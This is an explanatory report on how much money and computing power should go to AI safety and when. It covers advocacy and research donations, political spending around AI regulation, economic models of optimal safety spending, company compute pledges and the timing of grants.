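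A weak law can also use up political attention. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that passing it could prevent stronger regulation while the risks kept growing. Lawmakers who have just voted on AI safety may feel they have dealt with it. But the revised FRONTIER Act is stricter about state preemption than its first version, so an early proposal can also be a starting point.

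### What charities and political nonprofits can do

Most AI safety research groups in the United States are 501(c)(3) charities. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the charities can do only limited lobbying and can't support or oppose candidates. A political nonprofit, or 501(c)(4), can lobby without limit and take part in elections as long as its main purpose is social welfare, but its donors get no deduction. Private foundations can give to 501(c)(4)s only for nonpartisan work and with extra paperwork, so they have usually preferred charities.

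A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It must disclose its donors, but a 501(c)(4) nonprofit generally doesn't have to. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises political nonprofits that pass money to super PACs, because the public may never learn who originally gave it.

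### The case for moving donations to advocacy

*if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges individual donors to move their money from research charities to political nonprofits. Research groups such as Redwood Research, FAR.AI and the fellowship programme MATS had each received at least $30 million. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while 11 large technology companies spent over $105 million. The essay appeals to individuals because big foundations can't easily correct this imbalance. It also argues that research makes little difference if companies are free to ignore it, and that laws could make them use it.

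A donor who switches from a charity to a political nonprofit loses a tax deduction. Suppose someone with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a charity. The first $25,000, or 0.5% of income, is not deductible. Deducting the remaining $975,000 saves 35% of that amount in federal tax, or $341,250, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. If the donor gave that $658,750 to a political nonprofit instead, each dollar would have to do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar given to the charity to justify the switch. Someone earning $3 million who gives $15,000 gets no deduction either way, because the gift does not exceed 0.5% of income, so the two options cost the same.

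The lobbying comparison exaggerates the imbalance. The $105 million covers everything those companies lobby about, including matters unrelated to AI, and the $310,000 comes from a single safety group. Even so, OpenAI alone spent $2.99 million, about ten times as much as that group. The essay found only three policy grants among 158 that Coefficient Giving made in 2025, but a commenter named several more, including one to GovAI.

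Another commenter argued that the distinction between research and advocacy matters more than the one between charities and political nonprofits. Charities such as Palisade and PauseAI also do advocacy, within the legal limits, and they are short of money too. The commenter thought large funders dislike advocacy on extinction risk whatever the recipient's tax status. The author agreed that the research-advocacy distinction is more important, but still thought the funding shortage was worst among political nonprofits.

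It is also hard to tell which lobbyists are good, because much of their work happens in private. A reader of *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* made the same complaint about a list of groups seeking money. The closure of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, shows the difficulty. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* attributes it both to the group's own hiring mistakes and to funders who preferred research and set a very high bar for advocacy. A donor who blames only the funders could end up funding another group that makes the same hiring mistakes.

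Advocacy also cannot fully replace research. A law that requires safety tests is of little use until somebody knows how to run them well. Small projects can be short of money too, like the endorsed applications that grantmaking.ai couldn't fund. The essay's case is strongest for a small donor who gets no tax deduction and knows a particular advocacy group well. It is weaker as advice for all donors, and political money has grown a great deal since the essay appeared.

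### Anthropic's money and the groups on the other side

Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded the political nonprofit Public First Action to promote AI safeguards. It campaigns on child safety, support for workers and the risks of advanced AI. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, on the condition that neither donation be used to influence an election (Anthropic, 2026). The restriction may have little effect, since the group can use Anthropic's money to pay for education and free other donations for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to an associated super PAC that can spend it on elections (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026).

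Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's second donation came three weeks later and would have taken the total above $100 million. That is over 300 times what the Center for AI Safety's political arm spent on lobbying in 2025, so advocacy as a whole is no longer short of money, even if some smaller groups are.

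The main network on the other side, Leading the Future, had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push for them. Meta was spending a further $65 million on super PACs to elect state officials friendly to AI.

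Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote a state bill to regulate AI, became the two networks' best-known target when he ran for Congress. They spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). He lost in June, but said the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

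Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on those races and still had $34 million in cash. Most Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost anyway, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. That verdict is partisan, and one bad election for Republicans can't show what voters thought about AI. But a month later the main federal proposals all left stronger state laws in place, the opposite of what Leading the Future wanted. The Mythos announcement and the hacking incidents probably influenced those proposals more than either side's advertising did.

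## How much society and AI companies should spend on safety

The funders in Manifund's table will probably commit between $1.4 billion and $1.9 billion to AI safety in 2026. Whether that is too little depends on how large the risk is, what people would pay to reduce it and how far money can reduce it. Economists have tried to estimate how much society should spend, and a recent model addresses the similar question of how much computing power AI companies should devote to safety.

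### From the value of a life to 5% of GDP

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at around $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

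Jones applies this figure to a 1% chance that AI kills everyone:

- Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person.
- US GDP is about $85,000 per person, so each person would be willing to give up more than a year's output.
- If the catastrophe could happen at any time in the next two decades, people can spread the payment over 20 years. That comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of GDP, which Jones gives as 5%.

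The calculation counts only people alive today, so it avoids AlgorithmWatch's objection to sums that include trillions of future lives. A risk of 1% is also lower than many experts' estimates. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

Jones compares the result with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost about 4% of GDP while limiting a disease with a mortality risk of around 0.3%. A society will therefore sometimes accept very large costs to avoid a small risk of death, although Jones acknowledges that this doesn't show 4% was the right amount.

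The $100,000 is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk. If spending $5,000 a year removed only a tenth of it, they would be paying ten times what that reduction was worth to them.

### When the best spending is nothing

To allow for spending that only partly works, Jones built a model in which a typical person decides how much income to give up each year before a single moment of danger. The person keeps spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. Total spending, x, affects the risk as follows:

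risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly risk falls as spending rises. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. Jones sets α by assuming what share of the removable risk spending a year's GDP would eliminate.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
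| Risk of extinction without any spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10M | $5M–$15M |
| Years until the moment of danger | 10 | 5–20 |

With the baseline inputs, the model's optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Halving the initial risk lowers this to 8.3%. More effective spending can also lower it. If spending a year's GDP eliminated 80% of the removable risk, the optimum would be 12.5%, because less money would be needed to remove most of that risk.

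The best amount is zero when even the first dollar isn't worth spending. Jones's approximate condition for this is:

effectiveness × period length × willingness to pay < 1

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. Willingness to pay is the value of removing all of that risk, measured in years of consumption. Jones calculates the baseline willingness to pay for a 40-year-old who expects to live another 40 years. When the danger arrives in ten years, this person will have 30 years left, worth $7.5 million. After a small discount for the delay, that is about 120 times annual consumption of $56,000. Avoiding a 1% risk is therefore worth 1.2 years of consumption, and avoiding the half that can be removed is worth 0.6.

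The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. This is above one, so spending is worthwhile in the model. If money could remove only 10% of the risk instead of 50%, willingness to pay would fall to 0.12 and the product to 0.6, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times, drawing each input at random from its range. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year across the runs. The optimal amount was zero in 33.1% of runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. When Jones raised the maximum risk from 2% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%.

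### A mismatch in the model's units

These recommendations are higher than their inputs justify. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and, according to Jones's results, lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, so each person would pay four times what the benefit is worth.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption, but treats ten years of income as a single unit when calculating how much risk the spending removes. In effect, it counts the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

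*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an independent check from information security, Gordon and Loeb's 2002 finding that, under broad assumptions, optimal spending on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. Removing the last part of a risk usually costs more than it saves. The same limit applies to the exponential curve in Jones's model. The removable loss in the baseline is 0.5% of $10 million, or $50,000 per person, so optimal spending can't exceed about $18,400 per person over the ten years. That is roughly 2% of GDP a year, far below 15.8%.

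Removing the period length from the condition corrects the mismatch. The baseline product is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, or about 0.4 without Jones's approximation, so the first dollar would buy about 40 cents' worth of safety and the best amount to spend would be zero. The best amount would also be zero in most of the simulation's runs.

A higher risk restores the case for spending. At 5%, the lower of the survey medians, the first dollar would buy about $2 of safety, and the corrected model would recommend spending about 8% of GDP a year. Spending breaks even at a risk of about 2.4%. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% can favour large spending only by assuming that money reduces risk more effectively than in Jones's baseline.

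### What the next dollar would do

Jones chose plausible values for the effectiveness figures and did not estimate them from data. In slides from July 2025, Jones listed as open questions how much society currently spends on reducing AI risk and what evidence there is that such spending works. The slides also give a quick estimate that 1.8% of GDP could be worth spending. The March draft reached the same figure with a risk ten times higher and an assumed effectiveness ten times lower. The exact percentage deserves little weight because these inputs changed tenfold in four months without new evidence.

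The model is even less informative about a grant to an existing organisation. If spending a year of US GDP, about $29 trillion, would eliminate half of the removable risk, the model's curve implies that the first $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by about one in eight million. That would save about 40 expected lives in the United States, worth $400 million. If the first $1 billion instead lowered that chance by one in 100,000, it would save about 3,400 expected lives, worth $34 billion.

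The second figure could be right even if spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate only half of the removable risk. The first billion dollars might pay for basic safety tests that nobody has designed yet, and later billions for small improvements to those tests. Returns diminish on Jones's curve only at the scale of a whole economy, so the first billion and the hundredth come out almost equally useful. To judge a deception-testing group's request for $1 million, a funder needs evidence about what that group would do with the money.

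"Mitigation" also covers much more than research grants. The 4% of GDP that Americans gave up during the pandemic was mostly lost economic activity, such as meals they didn't eat in restaurants. For AI, the equivalent costs would include delaying a profitable model, securing data centres and moving chips from customers to safety work. A company that delayed a model for six months could bear a large cost without any money going to safety organisations.

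Even 1% of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, more than 150 times what the 13 funders are likely to commit in 2026. The field could not soon make good use of anywhere near that much money. Jones's argument is therefore a better case for accepting slower or more expensive AI development than for multiplying grants by 150.

### Whether to accept the risk at all

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) also argue that the world spends too little on AI safety. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. Jones assumes that people will develop advanced AI and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. Growiec and Prettner also ask whether a planner acting for all of humanity should accept the technology at all.

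They compare futures in which AI takes over the world's main decisions. In the best one, its goals match human flourishing and the economy grows as fast as computing hardware, which has historically grown 20–30% a year. In others, humanity dies out, immediately or later. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to avoid even a small risk of extinction and might prefer not to develop such AI if no amount of money could remove the risk.

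The result depends on how much extra wealth improves people's lives. Growiec and Prettner's main case assumes a limit on the well-being a person can get from consumption at any one time. Someone near that limit would gain little from becoming ten times richer but would lose all their future well-being by dying. Without a limit, a rich enough future can outweigh the risk of extinction, although the planner would still pay a lot to reduce that risk.

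Jones's slides summarise an earlier paper on how much risk of extinction people would accept in return for faster growth. Suppose AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carried a one-time risk of killing everyone. Under a common formula in which the benefit of wealth has no upper limit, people would accept a 33% risk. If the benefit of extra wealth diminished faster, they would accept 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even these more cautious people would accept a risk of about 25%, since they would be trading one cause of death for another.

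Growiec and Prettner call current spending alarmingly low, mainly because of how much the planner would pay. Their argument has the same gap as Jones's. A planner might be willing to pay trillions to remove the risk and still be right to refuse another billion for research that would hardly change it. The argument is a good reason to look hard for effective safety work, but it isn't evidence that such work is available at a given price.

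### Applying the same method to present harms

The calculation works for any harm that has a probability, a value and a cost of prevention. Suppose chatbots contribute to 60 deaths a year. At $10 million each, the annual loss is $600 million, and under Gordon and Loeb's rule, spending to prevent them should not exceed about $220 million a year. A safeguard that cost $50 million a year and prevented six of the deaths would be worthwhile, because it would avert $60 million in losses.

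On this measure, the $100 million a year that foundations have committed to present harms would be worth spending if it prevented ten deaths a year. The $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion for AI safety would have to prevent 140 to 190 expected deaths. If only American deaths are counted, that is equivalent to lowering the chance of extinction by about one in two million. Both targets look modest, so the method could easily justify spending more on both.

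Evidence about what works is usually better for present harms than for catastrophic risk. A company can compare how its chatbot responds to suicidal users before and after a change, and a health agency can follow what happens to those users. Nobody can run a similar comparison for extinction, so a researcher who makes models less deceptive has to guess how much that lowers the risk.

Harm from discrimination is harder to value. If biased software rejects a qualified applicant, someone else usually gets the job. Total wages hardly change, so adding up everyone's income would show almost no harm. That total would leave out the injustice to the rejected applicant and the effect of the same group losing out repeatedly. Even counting only the victims' lost wages would give less weight to bias against low-paid workers. Economists can put a price on fairness, but that price depends on a moral judgement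 that the $10 million figure doesn't settle.

Companies may also spend too little on safety because they bear only part of the harm. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm deciding how much to spend defending its AI systems. The best amount depends on a measure of the AI's capability multiplied by a measure of what a breach would cost the firm. If the product is one or less, the firm does best to spend nothing, much as in Jones's condition. Above one, the best spending per unit of AI deployed is one less than the square root of the product, so a product of 4 would justify one unit of defence per unit of AI.

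A firm that ignored losses to outsiders could get a product of 0.8 and spend nothing, even though the product would be 4 if it counted those losses. The gap would be much larger for extinction, since no company counts everyone else's lives in its accounts. Jones suggests one possible remedy, a tax on AI chips that would fund safety research.

### What companies have promised and what they use

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI that is smarter than humans. It promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips. The team's co-leaders, Ilya Sutskever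 and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people.

daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later *New Yorker* investigation that put the team's share at 1–2%. OpenAI has since described the pledge as covering AI safety in general, which would allow it to count work by other teams.

The wording made the promise hard to check. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year or most of the total in the fourth year. The promise also applied only to computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company starts with 100 units of computing power and triples its supply every year, it has 2,700 units after three years. It could then keep such a promise by giving the team 20 units, or 0.7% of the total.

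In a 2024 *Science* paper, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for a much larger commitment of at least a third of AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Spending set as a percentage of each year's budget grows with the company, which avoids one of the problems with OpenAI's pledge. "Ethical use" includes work on present harms, so a company could meet part of the target by testing its products for bias.

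Anthropic has published one of the few recent figures for comparison. Safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing power from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Raising that share to the proposed third would take more than a fivefold increase. But the proposal covers whole budgets, including salaries, and safety research may use less computing power per person than training large models does, so safety could make up well over 6% of Anthropic's research budget.

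Six per cent of research computing is still a lot of money at Anthropic's scale. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If research used between half and three-quarters of that, safety's six per cent of research spending would have been $300 million to $450 million. That is $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year, about as much as the 13 funders are likely to commit this year. The estimate applies one week's figure to a whole quarter, so it is only rough.

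In August 2026, OpenAI published another 20% figure that is easy to confuse with its pledge. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that a new system for monitoring the riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute that work uses. The extra compute is used to supervise AI development, and possibly none of it goes to research on making later models safer.

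### Who should give up the computing power

An AI company can give safety researchers more computing power by taking it from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two sources by modeling an imagined 18-month period that starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it surpasses top experts. At the start, the company gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers.

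In the model, the danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Some of the risk builds up each month that people use a powerful AI system, and some comes with each increase in capability. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later risk. Half of this learning happens without dedicated computing power, for example by studying systems already in use. The other half depends on dedicated computing power and has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

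Taking the chips from customers reduces their service but doesn't delay any new models. Taking them from capability research delays the end of the period by 0.11 months for each percentage point. This delay gives safety researchers more time before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also prolongs exposure to the existing ones. On balance, a chip taken from capability research reduces risk by 25% more than one taken from customers.

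Taking chips from capability research can still cause a greater loss than taking them from customers, because customers also lose from the delay. In the model, capability research ends once AI surpasses the experts, which frees half of the chips. If customers could then use 95% of the company's computing power, up from 45%, every month of delay would postpone a large improvement in service, and taking chips from customers straight away would cause the smaller loss. But if data centres built for training couldn't serve customers, the customers' share would stay at 45%. They would lose much less from a delay, so taking chips from capability research would cause the smaller loss. The two losses are equal if customers get 63.5% of the computing power after capability research ends.

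Gan's main case limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months of average service. Without any change, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Raising safety's share of chips to 14.8% throughout, with all the extra chips taken from customers, lowers it to 58%. Giving safety more than a third of the chips at the start, then reducing its share as capability grows, lowers it to 51% for the same loss of service. This works better because knowledge gained early protects against almost all of the later risk, and customers lose less service per chip while the models are still relatively weak.

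The 75% is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and neither it nor the 51% is a forecast. Gan also assumed, based on that example, that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and set the productivity of safety research to match. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the same policy lowers it to 14%.

The benefit depends heavily on how productive safety research is. As in Jones's model, the most important input has the least evidence behind it. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, the risk is 97.9% without extra safety work, and raising safety's share to 14.5% lowers it only to 96.8%. With the original productivity, the same change cuts the risk by 17 percentage points.

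The starting risk doesn't affect whether a company loses less by taking computing power from capability research or from customers, but other inputs can. When capability research uses more than about 64% of the company's computing power, the company loses less by taking it from research, regardless of how much customers could use later, because each percentage point taken then slows research less. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan takes this as a reason for Anthropic to slow capability research instead of rationing customers further. However, the 73% includes free users and internal work, so the research share could be below 64%.

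The last three rows of the table use Gan's formulas to calculate what the earlier proposals would require of such a company. They cover a fifth of all computing power, the most generous reading of OpenAI's pledge, and a third of research computing power, a rough version of Bengio's proposal.

| Allocation | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 5% | 45% | None |
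| Gan's constant share, taken from customers | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 11.5% of services |
| A fifth of all computing power, taken from customers | 50% | 20% | 30% | 18% of services |
| A third of research computing power, taken from customers | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% of services |
| A third of research computing power, taken from capability research | 36.7% | 18.3% | 45% | Finishing 1.8 months later |

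A delay of 1.8 months seems small for a proposal of this scale, because the company's computing power doubles every six months in the model. A company racing a close rival might still refuse it. Gan leaves out the rival's response and only requires that no stage of development fall more than 12 months behind.

### Checking the share

A required share would work only if outsiders could check it. Companies could relabel capability research as safety research, and some projects are both, such as work on making models follow instructions more reliably. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 avoids this problem because, as Gan notes, it doesn't require any particular amount of computing power for safety.

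Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power. Anthropic's own figure of 6% relied on staff labelling a week's work as best they could. That method is acceptable for a voluntary estimate but too weak for enforcing a law.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a stricter system. Companies would log every job that runs on their chips, publish the totals every two weeks and let an independent auditor verify them. Companies would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that they had classed as having little effect on capabilities. Any work that made AI noticeably more powerful would count as capability research, even if it also improved safety.

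This definition prevents a company from meeting a target by renaming its ordinary research, but it excludes safety work that happens to improve a product. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that isn't slowing down, capability research uses 64% of its computing power, and research with little effect on capabilities uses 4%. They think thorough auditing could limit errors to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all computing power, auditors could tell whether a company had moved a quarter of its chips to safety work, but they could miss a change from 4% to 8%.

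## Whether to spend now or save for later

A funder that has decided how much to give also has to decide when. Suppose a foundation has $10 million for research on catastrophic risk. If it invests the money at 7% a year, it will have $11.4 million in two years, enough for about 14% more research. But by then AI may have caused a catastrophe, or advanced so far that new research can't affect the outcome. If the chance of either is p, waiting will fund (1 − p) × $11.4 million of useful research on average, which is less than the foundation could fund now if p is above about 13%.

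A longer wait or a higher return raises the threshold. It is 29% for a five-year wait at a 7% annual return, and 31% for a two-year wait at 20%.

Present harms have no single deadline, so whether to wait depends on what the money buys. Suppose $10 million would pay for a safeguard that prevents 500 wrongful rejections by hiring software every year. Waiting two years would allow 1,000 rejections that the safeguard would have prevented, and the extra $1.4 million in investment returns would have to prevent at least as many to make up for them. If the money paid for legal advice to rejected applicants instead, waiting would help 14% more people, though not the same people.

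### Hiring, learning and falling returns

Grants take time to produce research. If a group needs a year to hire and train people, a grant made in December 2026 starts producing results in late 2027, and one made two years later starts in late 2029. Waiting therefore gives up the work of 2028 and 2029, when AGI would arrive if Hassabis's estimate of two to three years is right. It also slows the growth of research teams, since a researcher hired in 2027 could be supervising others by 2029.

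Funders may have reason to wait if they expect to know more later. The philosopher MacAskill includes this reason in a framework for timing donations, which Harris outlines in *Summary: When should an effective altruist donate?* Suppose a funder must choose between two ways of testing models for deception without knowing which one works. A grant made today has a 50% chance of backing the right one. If the answer will be known in two years, waiting is better unless the chance of being too late exceeds 56%. But somebody has to pay for the work that reveals the answer, so it won't be found if every funder waits.

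Diminishing returns are a reason to spread spending over time. Under one common assumption, doubling the field's annual research spending produces only 1.23 times as much progress. Splitting a budget evenly over two years then achieves 62% more than spending it all in one. Even ignoring interest, splitting is better unless there is more than a 77% chance that the second half comes too late. This applies to the field as a whole. A single $10 million grant is about 0.5% of what the main funders expect to commit this year, so a donor giving that amount can spend it all at once with little effect on returns.

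### A model that favours spending faster

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, put all of these factors except better knowledge into one model. An imaginary funder controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk, about $4 billion at the start, and decides each year how much to spend on research and on influence over AI developers and policymakers. With Cook and Corlouer's main inputs, money (M) and research (R) change as follows:

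change in M = rM − spending on research − spending on influence

change in R = (spending on research)^0.3 − 0.03R

Here r is the annual growth rate of unspent money, which starts at 20% and falls towards 8.5%. The exponent of 0.3 produces the falling returns described above. Each year, 3% of the research stock goes out of date. Influence fades much faster, losing half its value in under three years, and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

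Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. As preparedness grows, the chance that AGI goes well rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. The user enters timelines, meaning a probability for each date AGI might arrive. A computer then searches for the spending schedule that gives the best overall chance of success, weighting each date by its probability. Money left over when AGI arrives has no value.

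The table shows the best average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures for the hard cases in different places.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The hard row varies most because the curve starts out nearly flat when the problem is hard, so the first few billion dollars barely improve the odds. A funder with decades left does better by saving until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, while a funder with eight years has to try right away.

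Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%. Open Philanthropy, for example, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, and Cook and Corlouer assumed that at least a sixth of its $17.8 billion was meant for AI risk.

Spending too slowly mattered much more in some cases than in others. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule improved the result by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 date, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 date.

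The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook admitted spending only about five minutes on some of them. When Cook later let nearly all of them vary at random, the best fixed rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are still above 3%, but much closer to the bottom of the original range than to the top.

One early reader objected to the idea of a single funder because real funders respond to each other, so one might hold back if it expects another to spend. The reader also found mistakes that seemed large enough to make the exact percentages unreliable. Cook replied that the main example, an error about last-minute spending, didn't affect the headline results.

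The model's estimate of donors' wealth also went out of date almost immediately. More than half of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer attributed to the wider community of donors belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within three weeks of publication. The collapse showed that money saved for later can be lost. Without Bankman-Fried's fortune, the community's money would have grown by about 6% a year since 2015, not 20%. Slower growth lowers the best spending rate in the model, though Cook and Corlouer still found that funders were spending less than that rate.

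### A model that favours saving

Dickens (2021) used a simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* and reached a conclusion more favorable to saving. In the model, a funder decides once a decade how much of its capital to spend on safety research and invests the rest. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. Everyone dies if the funder has not paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives. If it has, humanity survives and the funder can spend any remaining money on other good things.

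In this model, the best choice when AGI is very unlikely in the coming decade is to spend nothing and invest everything. If the median date for AGI is 2050, spending peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median date is a century away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even if the median date is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year, the minimum that Cook and Corlouer recommended.

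The difference arises mainly because the two funders value leftover money differently. Cook and Corlouer's funder has no use for money after AGI arrives, so it saves only to spend more on safety before then. Dickens's funder gives up something valuable with every dollar it spends. In an earlier draft of Dickens's essay, leftover money also had no value, and the funder spent far more each decade, sometimes everything it had.

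Dickens also assumed that money turns into research instantly and at any scale. This makes waiting look safer than it is, because a real funder can't hire a thousand experienced researchers in the final year. In Cook and Corlouer's model, diminishing returns make that kind of last-minute rush less effective.

Dickens measured the value of leftover money by its logarithm and gave extinction a value of zero, so the model's best spending rate depends on the unit of money. In dollars, halving $10 billion lowers the value by 3%, from 23.0 to 22.3. In billions of dollars, the same loss lowers it by 30%, from 2.3 to 1.6. A funder using the second scale would be much less willing to spend, even though the facts about AI are the same. The model is therefore better evidence that shorter timelines call for faster spending than for any particular rate of spending.

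### What shorter timelines change

In their most urgent cases, Cook and Corlouer assumed a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by 2030, eight years after they wrote. Hassabis now estimates that it is two to three years away. In every row of Cook and Corlouer's table, the best spending rate is higher when AGI is expected sooner, so a funder who shares Hassabis's view and their other assumptions should probably spend at least 25–35% of its capital a year.

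Dickens's model can't represent a three-year deadline, because its funder makes one decision per decade. A rate of 5% a year means spending about half the capital over ten years. If the funder had to spend all of that in the first three years, the rate would be about 17% a year. This conversion is rough, but it suggests that the models' spending rates differ much less when AGI is near.

The opening calculation gives a similar answer even for a sceptic such as Erdil. Erdil sees a 20% chance of AI that outdoes every human expert before 2029, about two years away, which is above the 13% threshold. Someone who accepts this estimate and thinks safety research would be useless once such AI exists should spend now, but someone who expects money to remain useful then has less reason to hurry.

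*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimated how much a funder gains by correcting its timelines and adjusting its spending to match. A funder that was nearly certain of a 2039 median date, then became convinced of 2027 and changed its plans, improved its expected result by about 40%. A change of mind in the other direction improved it by about 20%. Shifts in belief of less than ten percentage points made almost no difference, so a funder doesn't need to revise its budget after every new forecast.

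*We need unhobbled donors*, an online essay, makes the stronger claim that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. Cook's results support this only in part. The largest loss in the follow-up came when making AGI safe was hard and the funder was wrongly confident that AGI would arrive soon. Such a funder spends heavily without reaching the point where extra money helps most, then has too little left for the years when more money would have helped.

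Short timelines may also matter less to funders than to researchers. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research group Forethought, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It suggests that people who can already do useful work should concentrate on the earliest date. Funders may achieve more by planning for 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in two years. Some work for 2035 still has to start early, such as outreach to students and support for junior political candidates, because it takes years to produce results.

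### The risk of preparing for the wrong kind of AI

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave another reason to be careful about early work. In *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, a Future of Life Institute interview from around 2018, he said that research for distant scenarios might turn out to be "completely confused" because researchers weren't thinking about the right things. For example, they could spend years making neural networks transparent, only for somebody to build AGI in a completely different way. Researchers have more influence over nearer scenarios, which they can picture more accurately.

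That example has not come true so far, since the leading models are still neural networks, but the general problem remains. Cook and Corlouer guessed that only 1–30% of the research on 2022's language models would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. Their equation uses a more optimistic rate of loss, 3% a year, which would leave 43%. A faster loss would strengthen the case for saving in their 2050 scenarios.

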